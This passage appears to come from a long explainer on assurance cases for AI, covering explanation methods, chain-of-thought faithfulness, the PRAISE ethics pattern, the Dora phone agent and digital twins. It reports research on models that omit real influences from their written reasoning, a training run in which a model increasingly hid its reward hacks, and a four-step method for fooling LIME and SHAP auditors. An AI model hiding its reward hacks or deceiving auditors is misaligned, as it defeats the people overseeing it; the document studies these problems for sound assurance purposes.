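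This is right about the sequence of steps, but both networks remain unexplained. A clinician who agrees with the map but disagrees with the diagnosis cannot find out which part of the map led to the diagnosis. Ward and Habli avoid overclaiming by defining "interpretable" in this case to mean that the system's logic is transparent. A reviewer who skipped the definition could easily take the goal claim to mean much more.

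### Explanations as evidence for safety

A team can also use explanations as evidence in an assurance case for another property, such as safety. In *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare*, Jia, McDermid and colleagues (2021) do this in a partial safety case for a model that predicts whether an intensive-care patient will be ready to come off a ventilator within the next hour. The safety requirement is that the prediction is timely, because doctors may have to put the breathing tube back urgently if they remove it too early, and leaving it in too long risks complications such as pneumonia.

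Jia and colleagues first had to justify using a neural network that nobody can interpret directly. The network scored 0.923 for telling patients who were ready from those who were not, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while logistic regression, which is easier to interpret, scored 0.827. They cite this gap as their reason for choosing the network and explaining it afterwards. In the same comparison, a random forest (0.748) did worse than a single decision tree (0.808). This is unusual, and a reviewer might ask how carefully the team tuned the alternatives.

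Three kinds of explanation support the safety case. Influence functions estimate which training cases most affected a prediction. Feature importance ranks the model's inputs. A counterfactual is an altered version of a patient's data that changes the prediction.

| Explanation | Finding | What it supports | A reviewer's question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influential training cases | For one test case, 3 of the 15 most harmful training cases were patients who had needed the tube put back | Leaving such patients out of the training data | What share of the training data were they? |
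| Feature importance | Sedation, oxygen level, ventilator mode and two airway pressures mattered most; age, gender and ethnicity hardly mattered | The model relies on clinically sensible factors | Does an average over all patients hide exceptions? |
| Counterfactuals | For one 78-year-old, the smallest change found altered 5 of 25 inputs | The prediction for this patient is robust | Would a smaller change have been enough? |

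The software produced only three counterfactuals for the 78-year-old. Two changed five inputs and the third changed nine. Jia and colleagues treat five as the minimum, but three examples are too few to rule out a counterfactual that changes fewer inputs. They acknowledge that one patient is not enough to show that the model is robust, and they mark the claim as incomplete in their diagram.

Reusing the low importance of ethnicity as evidence of fairness would also be a mistake. The model's inputs include readings from pulse oximeters, which measure blood oxygen through the skin and tend to read too high for patients with darker skin. The model could therefore make more mistakes about these patients even if it gave ethnicity no weight.

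Jia and colleagues conclude that explanations are a valuable part of a safety case but cannot assure safety by themselves. An explanation shows which factors the model used, but clinicians still have to judge whether it should have used them. They also quote the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who objects that explanations added afterwards "must be wrong" because a completely faithful explanation could replace the model.

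### How feature attribution works

Feature attribution divides a prediction among the inputs that produced it. One widely used method, SHAP, relies on a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a cooperative game among the players. The features are the players, and v(S) is the model's average output when only the features in the set S are known. With n features, the share of feature i is

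φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S with i added) − v(S) ]

where the sum covers every set S that does not contain i. This amounts to revealing the features one at a time, noting how much the output changes when feature i appears, and averaging over every possible order.

Suppose that a simplified version of the diabetes tool uses only BMI and age, and gives these risks for one patient:

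| What is known | Average predicted risk |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% |
| BMI only | 16% |
| Age only | 14% |
| BMI and age | 30% |

If BMI comes first, it adds 6 points and age then adds 14. If age comes first, it adds 4 points and BMI then adds 16. The averages are

BMI: (6 + 16) ÷ 2 = 11 points
Age: (14 + 4) ÷ 2 = 9 points

The two shares add up to 20 points, which is the difference between this patient's risk and the average. A clinician should not conclude that losing weight would lower the patient's risk by 11 points. The calculation describes the model's output, and the model may have learned a correlation with no causal basis.

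The calculation also depends on how the software treats an unknown feature. The model cannot run without an age, so the software has to use ages from other patients, and it can choose those patients in more than one way. Suppose another model uses only BMI, waist size always rises and falls with BMI, and the model gives a patient a 30% risk when the average is 10%. If the software fills in an unknown BMI from patients chosen at random, knowing the waist size makes no difference, and BMI receives all 20 points. If it chooses patients with the same waist size, waist size alone determines the prediction, and BMI and waist size receive 10 points each.

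Both calculations are correct. But if the model used postcode, and postcode were correlated with ethnicity, one calculation would give ethnicity no share and the other a substantial one. A team that cites attributions in a fairness case has to state which calculation it used and why.

The full calculation soon becomes impractical. The real diabetes model uses 20 variables, which form more than a million sets, so software usually has to estimate the shares or use a shortcut suited to one type of model.

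### Attributions that miss the model or hide a feature

A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a classifier. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) tested whether such maps depend on the classifier. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers and redrew the maps. They also trained networks on data with randomly shuffled labels. In both tests, a map that explains what the network has learned should change. Two methods, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, kept producing much the same maps, which resembled the outlines of objects in the image. Such maps can look convincing because a person would also look at those outlines.

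Simple gradients and a method called Grad-CAM passed the randomisation test. Jia and colleagues point out that another evaluation ranked Grad-CAM highly but not simple gradients, and that researchers have not agreed on a set of measures. Passing a randomisation test is therefore a minimum requirement.

Slack and colleagues (2020) showed how a developer could deceive an auditor on purpose. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, they attacked SHAP and another popular method, LIME, which fits a simple model to the complex model's behaviour around one prediction. Both methods feed the model many altered inputs, and these often look unlike any real person. The attack makes use of this:

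1. Build a biased model that decides by race alone.
2. Build a harmless model that decides by an irrelevant feature.
3. Train a detector to tell real people's data from the altered inputs.
4. Use the biased model for real people and the harmless one for everything else.

Using the COMPAS data, the researchers made LIME rank the irrelevant feature first instead of race, although the combined system still judged real defendants by race. SHAP resisted the attack better but also often failed to reveal the bias. An auditor who compared the system's decisions for black and white defendants would have found the problem at once.

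An explanation can deceive people without anyone intending it to. Ward and Habli cite work by Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) on explanations that closely match a model's outputs but still mislead people. Several different explanations can fit the same model equally well, and a small change in the data can produce a different one. The 2021 survey *Responsible and Regulatory Conform Machine Learning for Medicine* therefore advises great care with saliency maps and LIME in medicine.

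Bilodeau and colleagues (2024) later strengthened the criticism in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. They proved that for moderately complex models, SHAP and similar methods can do no better than random guessing at some basic questions about a model's behaviour, such as whether a small increase in one feature would raise the output. They recommend defining the exact question and then running the model repeatedly to answer it. For the triage tool, this would mean varying the heart rate and recording the score to find out whether a faster heart rate raises it.

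In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues traced some of the internal steps behind particular answers from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, then altered those steps to check that the answers changed as expected. Such experiments are much stronger evidence of faithfulness than an explanation that merely looks plausible. But the researchers reported satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so an assurance case could not yet rely on the method for every decision.

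Feature attributions remain useful for finding faults. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* describes a pneumonia detector that relied on hospital-specific marks on the X-rays instead of signs of disease. An attribution that highlights the corner of an X-ray gives developers good reason to investigate, but highlighted lungs are much weaker grounds for confidence in the detector, because attribution methods can produce a sensible-looking picture for the wrong reasons.

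### The written reasoning of language models

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, which can look like a better explanation. An employer might want to cite this text as the reason for rejecting an applicant. But the text may not give the real reason, since models in the hiring experiments by Karvonen and Marks justified biased decisions in neutral terms. Lindsey and colleagues found a simpler example. When asked how it had added 36 and 59, Claude described the standard method of carrying the one. Internally, it had estimated the total and worked out the last digit separately, then combined the two.

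Researchers have measured faithfulness in several ways, with very different results. In 2025, Anthropic added hints about the answer to questions. Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026) reports that when Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its answer to match a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about one time in four. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Conmy, 2025) used ordinary questions without hints, asking models "Is X bigger than Y?" and, separately, "Is Y bigger than X?" Sometimes the models answered yes to both or no to both and gave a coherent argument each time. The rate of this unfaithful reasoning reached 13% for some production models but was only 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning on.

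One model thus left out the real influence about 75% of the time in one study and 0.04% of the time in the other. The figures are compatible because Anthropic counted only cases in which a hint had already changed the answer, whereas Conmy looked for contradictions across ordinary pairs of questions. A model that consistently used the same undisclosed shortcut would not contradict itself, so Conmy's test would miss the shortcut. A supplier that reports "99.96% faithful" has to say which test produced the number.

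Another approach is to corrupt a model's written reasoning and check whether its answers get worse. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) inserted five kinds of fault into the reasoning steps of 13 models working on mathematical problems. Arithmetic errors reduced the accuracy of small models by 50 to 60%, but reduced that of larger models much less. Unnecessary extra steps reduced accuracy by no more than 6%, even in the smallest models. The small models' answers evidently depended on the written steps. The result for larger models is harder to interpret, because a model may recover either because it detected the error or because it never relied on the text. The first explanation would support the claim that the written reasoning is faithful and the second would undermine it, but accuracy alone cannot distinguish them.

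Training can also make written reasoning less faithful. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for reward hacking accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking is when a model earns a high score in training without doing the task properly. The details come from a passage in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The run was small, and Google released no model from it.

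During the run, terms associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks rose in line with the signs, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number of unmentioned hacks rose from about 11 to about 46. In a comparable run where the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks at roughly the same rate, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions in the first run.

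Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. An employer could not detect such a penalty by reading the finished model's output, because the penalty would make the reasoning look cleaner. To rely on written reasoning as an explanation, the employer would need both a test of faithfulness and the supplier's account of how it trained the model.

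Faithfulness test results can also become obsolete when a better test appears. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro has an unusually strong ability to control its written reasoning, which nobody knew at its release because the relevant benchmark did not exist. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening.

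As with attributions, a suspicious explanation is more informative than a reassuring one. Naru News describes an OpenAI study in which a monitor that saw only a model's actions caught 60% of attempts to cheat by ending tests early, while a monitor that also read the model's reasoning caught 95%. This is a strong reason to check a hiring model's reasoning for signs of discrimination, but it does not justify telling a rejected applicant that the reasoning fully explains the decision.

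### Whether explanations improve decisions

An explanation can be faithful to the model without helping anyone. *What Clinicians Want* (2019) reported a pilot study with ten people in clinical roles and defined explainability by how it helps clinicians "calibrate" their trust in a model. To be well calibrated, a nurse has to trust the tool more when it is right and less when it is wrong, so an explanation that raises her trust in both cases does not achieve this.

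*The Human Body is a Black Box* (2019) questioned whether clinicians have the technical knowledge that many explanations require. The survey *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care* (2020) concluded that the benefits of explainability still had to be proved in practice. Later experiments have had mixed results.

Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, asked people to judge the sentiment of reviews and answer questions from a law school admission test, with advice from an AI system about as accurate as they were. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether or not it was correct. Explanations did not make the person and system together more accurate than when people saw only the system's answer and its confidence.

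In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave 457 clinicians written cases of acute respiratory failure. Without help, the clinicians diagnosed 73% of the cases correctly.

| Help from the AI model | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Standard model, no explanation | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with explanation | +4.4 points |
| Deliberately biased model, no explanation | −11.3 points |
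| Deliberately biased model with explanation | −9.1 points |

The explanations were pictures highlighting the regions of an X-ray that had influenced the model. When the model was biased, they could have alerted clinicians to the problem, but they improved performance only slightly, and the improvement could have been due to chance. The clinicians still did much worse than they would have done without the model. The harm from a bad model was several times larger than the benefit from a good one, so the hospital has more to gain from finding bias before deployment than from hoping that explanations will expose it afterwards.

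Simplicity does not guarantee better judgement either. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) asked people to estimate the prices of New York flats with the help of a model. Those who saw a simple, transparent model were better at predicting its output. But people who could see the model's workings were worse at noticing when it made a large mistake, apparently because they had too much information. If the study had only measured how well people predicted the model's output, the transparent version would have seemed a success.

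*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) reports more encouraging results from experiments in which people solved mazes with advice from an AI system. When the task was hard and the explanation made the advice easy to check, people accepted fewer wrong answers. A highlighted route through a maze is much easier to verify than a highlighted patch on an X-ray, which may account for much of the difference between the studies. The triage tool might help the nurse more by showing her an abnormal reading she can retake than by giving her a list of percentages.

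A hospital testing its tool's explanations should count the cases with wrong scores separately. Suppose nurses see 1,000 cases, the tool scores 900 correctly, and a nurse who rejects a correct score makes the wrong decision.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct scores that nurses accept | 765 of 900 | 855 of 900 |
| Wrong scores that nurses reject | 45 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
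| Correct decisions overall | 81% | 88.5% |

In this invented example, the nurses make better decisions on average because they trust a tool that is usually right, but they catch a third fewer of its mistakes. An assurance case could truthfully claim that explanations improve decisions, but not that they help nurses overrule the tool when it is wrong.

### Matching the claim to the evidence

The hospital states that nurses see the reasons for each score and can overrule it. It can now split this statement into claims about the model, about people's understanding, and about what the organisation did.

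| Claim | Evidence it needs | Evidence that would not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| The listed reasons are those that produced the score | A faithfulness test: change the listed measurements and compare the effect on the score with the effect of changing others | Clinicians find the reasons plausible |
| The explanation reflects what the model has learned | A faithfulness test: randomise the model, or train a copy on data with a planted cue, and see whether the explanation changes accordingly | The method is popular |
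| Nurses can recognise a wrong score | A comprehension test: nurses judge realistic cases, including wrong scores, under normal time pressure | Nurses say that they trust the tool |
| Patients understand why they are waiting | A comprehension test: patients, including some with limited English, restate the reason in their own words | A readability score for the leaflet |
| Nurses can overrule the tool in practice | A governance record: the policy, the overrides, the reasons and what followed | The screen has an override button |
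| The supplier did not train written reasoning to look acceptable | A governance record from the supplier, together with a faithfulness test | The reasoning contains nothing suspicious |

Evidence of one kind cannot make up for a lack of another. If nurses correctly understand a list of reasons that did not produce the score, the hospital has still misled them. When the hospital repeats tests after a model update, it should include the faithfulness tests.

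Governance records need testing too. *DEMM-Bench* (Solozobov, 2026) examines whether the records of AI agents contain enough to establish who made a particular decision, under what authority and on what basis. In 75% of 64 synthetic cases, a checker that looked only for an activity log overstated what the records established. Solozobov built the cases and their correct answers, so the figure does not estimate how often real records fall short. The same mistake is easy to make in an assurance case, where a link to a log can look like support for any claim about accountability. To test a hospital's records, a reviewer could choose one patient whose nurse overruled the tool and try to reconstruct what the nurse saw, why she disagreed and who followed it up.

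## Arguing that a system is ethically acceptable overall

Suppose the hospital has convincing cases for the safety, fairness and explainability of its triage tool. The tool misses few patients who will deteriorate, it misses them equally often in rich and poor districts, and nurses understand its scores. All three cases would remain true even if the hospital used the tool to justify cutting nursing posts, kept all the savings, and denied human assessment to patients who would prefer it.

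Kaas, Porter and colleagues (2023), in *Ethics in conversation*, imagine a diagnostic system that is perfectly effective, good value, explainable and unbiased. They argue that these qualities are not enough to justify deploying it, because a system that influences or makes decisions also changes how care works. Zhou and Chen's main claim, that a model meets its defined ethical requirements, is similarly incomplete if those requirements do not cover who benefits from the system.

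Separate cases can also hide burdens that add up. A small risk of injury, a small loss of privacy and a small loss of choice may each be tolerable, but one group may bear all three while another enjoys the benefits.

### The arguments in PRAISE

The top claim of Porter and colleagues' PRAISE pattern is that using the system for its intended purpose will be ethically acceptable in the intended context. By "ethically acceptable" they mean that the people affected could not reasonably reject the decision to deploy the system. The claim concerns use because people can misuse a well-designed system, and because good use cannot make up for unethical development.

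The pattern takes four principles from medical ethics: beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (not causing unjustified harm), respect for human autonomy, and justice. The justice argument directly supports the top claim, but it depends on the arguments for the other three principles, so a team would write those first.

In the beneficence argument, the team identifies the groups that could benefit from the system. For each benefit, it states the kind (financial or environmental, for example), how likely it is, how much it matters to the group, and how the team will check that it lasts. Claims about likelihood need empirical evidence. How much a benefit matters is harder to measure, and Porter and colleagues suggest consulting the groups themselves. They quote the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's warning that "real risks cannot be traded for hypothetical benefits". According to Kaas and colleagues,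 emerging regulation does not generally require developers to demonstrate a benefit, so a system could comply with the law and still fail to support this argument.

The non-maleficence argument has the same form, with hazards in place of benefits. It covers physical injury, psychological harm, invasions of privacy, discriminatory bias, economic exclusion and environmental damage. The team has to show that it has managed each risk as far as possible and that the remaining risk is tolerable. Engineers have long experience of setting limits for injury, but Porter and colleagues leave open whether there should be limits for anxiety or exclusion, and what they should be.

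The human autonomy argument covers the people closest to the system, such as users and bystanders. The team claims that the system does not unduly nudge, coerce or mislead them, that it acts on considerations they would endorse, that they can give or refuse informed consent, and that they can stop it if it goes wrong. Where individuals cannot feasibly consent, Porter and colleagues accept consent from a trustworthy regulator. This is a big concession, because it could cover every pedestrian on a street with driverless cars.

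Each of these arguments produces a matrix, a table that records the benefits, remaining risks or constraints on autonomy for each group. In the justice argument, the team considers the three matrices together and argues that the overall distribution is equitable. An equitable distribution must take account of existing injustices between groups, but it need not be equal.

Transparency supports all four arguments. The information the team provides has to be sufficient, true, relevant and clear, a standard that Porter and colleagues adapt from philosopher Paul Grice's rules for cooperative conversation. They do not make transparency a core principle, partly because a developer can hide bad intentions by providing too much information.

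Fairness comes up in both the non-maleficence argument, which covers discriminatory bias, and the justice argument, which covers the fair distribution of benefits and burdens. Porter and colleagues acknowledge that discrimination is usually considered an injustice and does not always cause harm, but they find it more practical to treat it as a hazard. A gap in false negative rates would therefore go into the matrix of remaining risks. A team might then come to think that benefits elsewhere can offset discrimination, but the people who suffer it may not agree.

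### The robo-taxi example

Porter and colleagues illustrate the pattern with an imaginary fleet of driverless taxis that carry passengers from a city's main railway station to places within a five-mile-wide area. The table combines the three matrices in simplified form. Entries in italics are additions to their example.

| Group | Benefit | Risk | Constraint on autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passengers | Easier and perhaps cheaper travel | Injury, anxiety, loss of privacy | The car may pick up people they do not want to travel with |
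| Pedestrians and residents | Safer streets, cleaner air | Injury, poorer detection of some groups, filming by the cars | The service may change their daily habits |
| Taxi drivers | None | Loss of work | *No say in the decision to replace them* |
| Workers who build and run the service | Pay | Exploitation in the supply chain | *Little power to refuse unsafe work* |
| Developer and operator | Profit | Financial, legal and reputational damage | Not assessed |
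| City council | Efficiency, lower costs | *Public anger after an accident* | Not assessed |

The justice argument begins by ruling out problematic role combinations, an idea from Hansson's work on risk. No group may bear risk without any benefit, and a group that bears risk for a minimal benefit must be compensated. Nobody directly at risk may have their autonomy unduly constrained. If the team cannot remove such a combination by changing the system, its use or its surroundings, Porter and colleagues assume that deployment would be unacceptable.

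The service fails this test for the taxi drivers. Suppose 10,000 passengers each gain £500 a year from the service and 100 drivers each lose £20,000. The gains total £5 million and the losses £2 million, so a simple cost-benefit analysis would favour the service by £3 million, but under PRAISE it could not go ahead on these terms. If the operator paid each driver £20,000 a year, the drivers would be no worse off financially, and £3 million of the benefit would remain.

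The result depends on how the team defines the groups. Porter and colleagues' list of who bears risk puts taxi drivers in the same group as pedestrians and residents. That group gets safer streets and cleaner air, so a team that assessed it as a single row would find no problem. The drivers' situation appears only when they have their own row, as in the discussion of role combinations. Reviewers should therefore look for people with very different prospects within one group. The team could also record a benefit for the drivers by giving each of them a few free rides. The rule about minimal benefits would then require compensation, but Porter and colleagues do not specify how much is enough.

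Next, the team considers whether the system would entrench existing inequalities, which can happen even if every group benefits. The service might also make travel easier for passengers as a whole but not for those with disabilities, because the cars are not accessible. It might displace cheaper transport, so that residents on low incomes have to go further to find an affordable ride. The team therefore needs evidence about the city as well as the cars.

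The last step is a procedure called reflective equilibrium. The team and representatives of the affected groups go back and forth between their intuitive judgements about the case, ethical principles, and technical, financial and legal facts. They propose adjustments until nobody has to make an unpalatable compromise to endorse the distribution. In the robo-taxi example, they might agree to the service on several conditions:

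- The council publishes data on air quality and reconsiders the service if it falls below an agreed level.
- The city changes the streets to protect vulnerable pedestrians.
- The developer and operator guarantee passengers' privacy.
- Taxi drivers receive compensation, for example through retraining or new jobs.

These conditions would become commitments in the assurance case, and evidence could later show whether anyone had kept them.

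Porter and colleagues take the term "reflective equilibrium" from the philosopher John Rawls, who used the method to work out principles of justice. Rawls sought coherence between a person's principles and judgements, but the robo-taxi group must also reach agreement among its members. Neither guarantees the other, since people with coherent views can still disagree, and a group can agree to an incoherent compromise because its members are tired.

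### What nobody could reasonably reject

The top claim comes from contractualism, a family of theories that hold that a principle is justified if free and equal people could agree to it. In Rawls's version, people choose principles from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their position in society. T. M. Scanlon's version lets people know who they are but assumes that they want principles that others with the same aim could not reasonably reject. Porter and colleagues concede that both versions involve a fiction. They prefer Scanlon's for practical use because they think people can commit to a shared aim more easily than pretend not to know who they are.

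Contractualists consider objections from each person's standpoint instead of adding up welfare. *Bounded Morality* (2026) models this by scoring a course of action by the welfare of whoever does worst:

score = min over people v of Σ γᵗ Uᵥ(t)

Here Uᵥ(t) is the welfare of person v at time t, γ reduces the weight of later welfare, and the sum runs over the period considered.

This model is simple to calculate, but it can miss a serious objection. Suppose a robo-taxi service raises a housebound passenger's welfare from 2 to 3 and lowers a taxi driver's from 8 to 4. The service passes because the lowest score rises, even though the driver loses half his welfare. Scanlon would compare the driver's objection to the service with the passenger's objection to going without it. The passenger's poor starting point may strengthen her objection, but the size of the driver's loss also counts.

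PRAISE's matrices record the effects of using the system. To judge whether refusing the system is reasonable, the team also needs to know what would happen without the system. If the alternative to robo-taxis is a better bus service, the drivers and passengers may both have good reason to reject the cars. Porter and colleagues expect that teams will often lack baseline data for such comparisons.

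### Who decides, and on what evidence

"Reasonably" gives the top claim much of its force but also makes it hard to refute. Porter and colleagues mean that nobody would have good reason to object, so a taxi driver who rejects the service has not disproved the claim. But if the operator can dismiss the driver's objection as unreasonable, the claim protects the operator. To prevent powerful parties from dominating the discussion, Porter and colleagues want strong representation of the most vulnerable groups and an independent person, such as an ethicist, to keep the focus on what everyone could accept. They also hold that people could reasonably reject a decision that powerful parties had dominated. How the discussion was conducted is therefore part of the evidence, although someone still has to judge it.

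The argument can also be circular. In the pattern, the equitable distribution is the reason nobody could reasonably reject deployment. If the team calls the distribution equitable only because reasonable people would accept it, neither claim supports the other. The team needs separate grounds for calling it equitable, such as the drivers having been offered jobs at similar pay.

Evidence can only partly support a claim about hypothetical agreement. A study can estimate how much income the drivers would lose, and a consultation can reveal what they object to, but neither can establish whether the loss makes their refusal reasonable. A survey in which 90% of residents approve of the cars would not settle whether refusal is reasonable either, since the other 10% might include everyone the cars often fail to detect. Actual objections are more useful than actual approval. If a blind pedestrian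 explains that she cannot hear the cars coming, the team has learned of a hazard and has to answer her objection regardless of the survey result.

Porter and colleagues do not provide a rule for groups that fail to agree. Their standard for agreement is demanding, because one party, such as an operator who does not want to pay compensation, could block it by calling any compromise unpalatable. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), which defends a contractualist approach to AI, responds to a similar worry. It argues that when a system has little effect on outsiders, disagreement merely means that people miss the gains from cooperating, but that disagreement is more dangerous when the system imposes large burdens on others. It also argues that aggregating everyone's preferences does not avoid conflict, because someone has to decide how to weigh them.

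Robo-taxis affect people who don't ride in them, so it matters what happens if the groups fail to agree. Passengers go without a convenience if the cars are not yet on the road, but if the cars are already running, pedestrians bear the risk while the talks continue. A team could deal with this by stating in advance that the service will stop, or shrink to the routes everyone accepts, unless the groups agree by a certain date.

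Even willing participants have to compare unlike things, such as a patient's health, a doctor's professional skill and a person's freedom to refuse. Kaas and colleagues call the lack of a common scale for these the problem of incommensurability. Scoring does not solve it, because people disagree about the weights. If a team scores easier travel at +4 and loss of privacy at −3, the total is +1 with equal weights but −2 if privacy counts double. The team can make some progress without a scale by adopting any change that helps one group and harms nobody. When no such changes remain, it has to decide whose objection is stronger. Kaas and colleagues want all affected groups to have a say in how to make these comparisons, but offer no method yet.

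How many groups to consider is also an open question. Porter and colleagues ask whether a team should include the miners who extract the minerals, the workers who label the training images, and future generations who will live with environmental damage. A narrow scope keeps the work manageable, but they warn that it could become "a form of wilful myopia". Future generations cannot attend a workshop, so any claim about what they could reject has to rest entirely on other people's judgement.

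Other critics object to starting from the four principles at all. In medical ethics, some philosophers think that hard cases are unique and that people should compare them with clearer cases instead of applying principles. Porter and colleagues reply that the two approaches are compatible, and they do not claim that their principles are necessary or sufficient for an ethical system. They answer Munn's complaint about conflicting principles by noting that the justice argument has a place for reasoning about trade-offs.

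### A voice agent that calls patients

Kaas and colleagues carried out the first case study of PRAISE on a real system, Dora, from the company Ufonia. Dora telephones patients and holds routine clinical conversations with them, most often after cataract surgery. It converts the patient's speech to text, classifies what the patient means, chooses a reply and speaks it. Patients need only a telephone. At the time of the study, 12 NHS trusts had commissioned Dora.

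The evidence about Dora's performance was fairly good. When compared with an ophthalmologist who did not know its decisions, Dora picked out 94% of the patients with a concern (its sensitivity) and correctly cleared 86% of the rest (its specificity). In a separate review of 1,015 calls, 742 patients answered and completed the call. Of these, 445 no longer needed an appointment with a clinician, which is 60% of those who completed the call and 44% of everyone Dora called. For the justice argument, a reviewer would want to know about the 273 patients who did not complete the call, because they may include many of those least able to use the service.

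Three York researchers and three employees of Ufonia, the company that sold Dora, wrote the study. They worked through PRAISE in four workshops to judge whether anyone could reasonably object to Dora. They had not yet brought in patient representatives or a wider group of frontline clinicians, managers and regulators, and they describe the results as interim.

They still found problems, mostly for clinicians. Dora may free clinicians from repetitive calls and let them use more of their skills. But if it handles the easy cases, they may see only difficult patients and burn out faster, and trainees may get less practice. Earlier work had examined risks to patients, hospitals and the developer more thoroughly than risks to clinicians.

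The autonomy workshop added to this concern. Hospitals decide whether to use Dora, so individual clinicians generally cannot give or refuse consent, and they have little chance to intervene once Ufonia has the list of patients. Kaas and colleagues noticed a trade-off between scale and supervision, since Dora can call 80 patients at once but no clinician could supervise 80 live conversations. They fear that the clinician will become a "moral crumple zone" and take the blame, much like the "liability sink" in the diabetes example. PRAISE does not cover this risk, because Porter and colleagues deliberately left responsibility out of the pattern and expected a separate argument to address it.

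Dora could also entrench inequalities between patients. It was unsuitable for people who did not speak English or had a cognitive impairment, and harder to use for those uncomfortable on the telephone. However, in one cataract service the average wait for follow-up had been six weeks, and the target after Dora's introduction was three to four weeks. Excluded patients might therefore still benefit from the clinicians' extra time, although the gap between them and other patients might grow.

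The team concluded that Dora did not clearly create any problematic role combinations, provided that its constraints on autonomy were not "undue". But they had not settled what "undue" means in health care. They observed that patients and clinicians in the NHS already have limited choice over many procedures, so Dora's constraints might not be disproportionate. This is a reasonable point about how much difference Dora makes, but a weak defence of the constraints, because the justice argument is meant to account for existing inequalities of power, not use them as the standard.

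Participants in the reflective equilibrium workshop did not try to reason behind a veil of ignorance. They proposed letting patients choose a human caller, providing a telephone number for patients with concerns, setting clearer rules about clinicians' responsibility, and reinvesting some of the gains in staff and infrastructure. Kaas and colleagues credit PRAISE with revealing issues they might otherwise have overlooked. They did not compare it with another method, so a well-run discussion without the pattern might have revealed the same issues. They also did not report whether Ufonia or the hospitals adopted the proposals.

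A later clinical trial addresses one of the exclusions by testing a version of Dora for speakers of ten languages other than English. Ufonia led the trial with Moorfields Eye Hospital and other partners, according to the University of York, which does not attribute it to the PRAISE study. By then Dora had conducted more than 60,000 NHS appointments. Ufonia was also extending Dora to chronic conditions such as osteoporosis, according to the BBC's *AI assistant eases NHS pressure in cataract care*. Patients with these conditions may receive calls for years, so the cataract case could not be reused for them unchanged.

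### PRAISE at the top of a safety case

The University of York's guide to the pattern, *Principles-Based Ethics Assurance (PRAISE)*, lists only one application, Dora. York's *Trustworthy Assurance for Autonomous Systems* describes research with the Alan Turing Institute into whether PRAISE and other York methods could give the Institute's approach a firmer foundation. Since then, the main development has been connecting PRAISE to engineering.

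*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) makes the ethics argument the top layer of a whole safety case. Beneath it is an argument that the complete system is safe, and beneath that are arguments about the AI models inside the system. The team can then trace a remaining hazard in a model up to the justice argument, where they decide whether the risk is proportionate, given who bears it and who benefits. The structure also applies to general-purpose models once they are part of a system used in a particular context.

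The justice argument is largely the same as in the original pattern. Habli and colleagues admit that few practical methods yet exist for turning ethical principles into requirements. They suggest one method for a robot that helps people dress at home. The robot's developers would consult the people involved and turn social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms into precise rules, which software can help check for conflicts.

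The robot can control the curtains, for example. One rule might require it to close them whenever the user is undressed, and another to obey the user's instructions. The rules conflict if an undressed user asks it to leave the curtains open. Software could detect the conflict, but people would have to choose between privacy and autonomy, and someone who lives on the tenth floor might choose differently from someone whose window faces the street.

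## Assurance cases for digital twins

A digital twin is a virtual representation of a physical system. It can take in new data from that system and make predictions. Engineers build twins of transport networks and energy systems, and researchers are building twins of human hearts. An assurance case for the hospital triage tool can describe one version of a model, but a twin has to keep matching a physical system as it changes. Its owners may also use it for several purposes, each with its own standard of accuracy.

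Bolton, Enzer and Schooling (2018), in *The Gemini Principles*, hold that a digital twin differs from other digital models in its connection to the physical system. This connection can be fast or slow. One of their examples is a model that uses live sensor readings to control equipment in real time. Another is a planning model that uses long-term records of infrastructure condition and affects the infrastructure only through investment decisions. A team can check the planning model's data before anyone relies on it. There is no time to do this with live data, so the team has to argue in advance that the software will catch late, missing or wrong readings.

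Bolton and colleagues also say that a twin's accuracy should suit its purpose, so the claim "the twin is accurate" is as incomplete as the claim "the tool is fair". Suppose a twin of an airspace predicts the position of each aircraft to within two nautical miles. This may be good enough to estimate how busy the airspace will be next summer, but it would be a poor basis for keeping aircraft five miles apart, because two aircraft could be up to four miles closer together than predicted.

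### The Gemini Principles and the TEA-DT project

The Centre for Digital Built Britain published the Gemini Principles in December 2018 to guide a planned "national digital twin", a network of connected twins of British infrastructure. The centre closed in 2022, but the principles remain in use.

| Heading | Principle | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Public good | Lasting benefit to the public |
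| | Value creation | Better performance and management of risk |
| | Insight | Measurable insight into the built environment |
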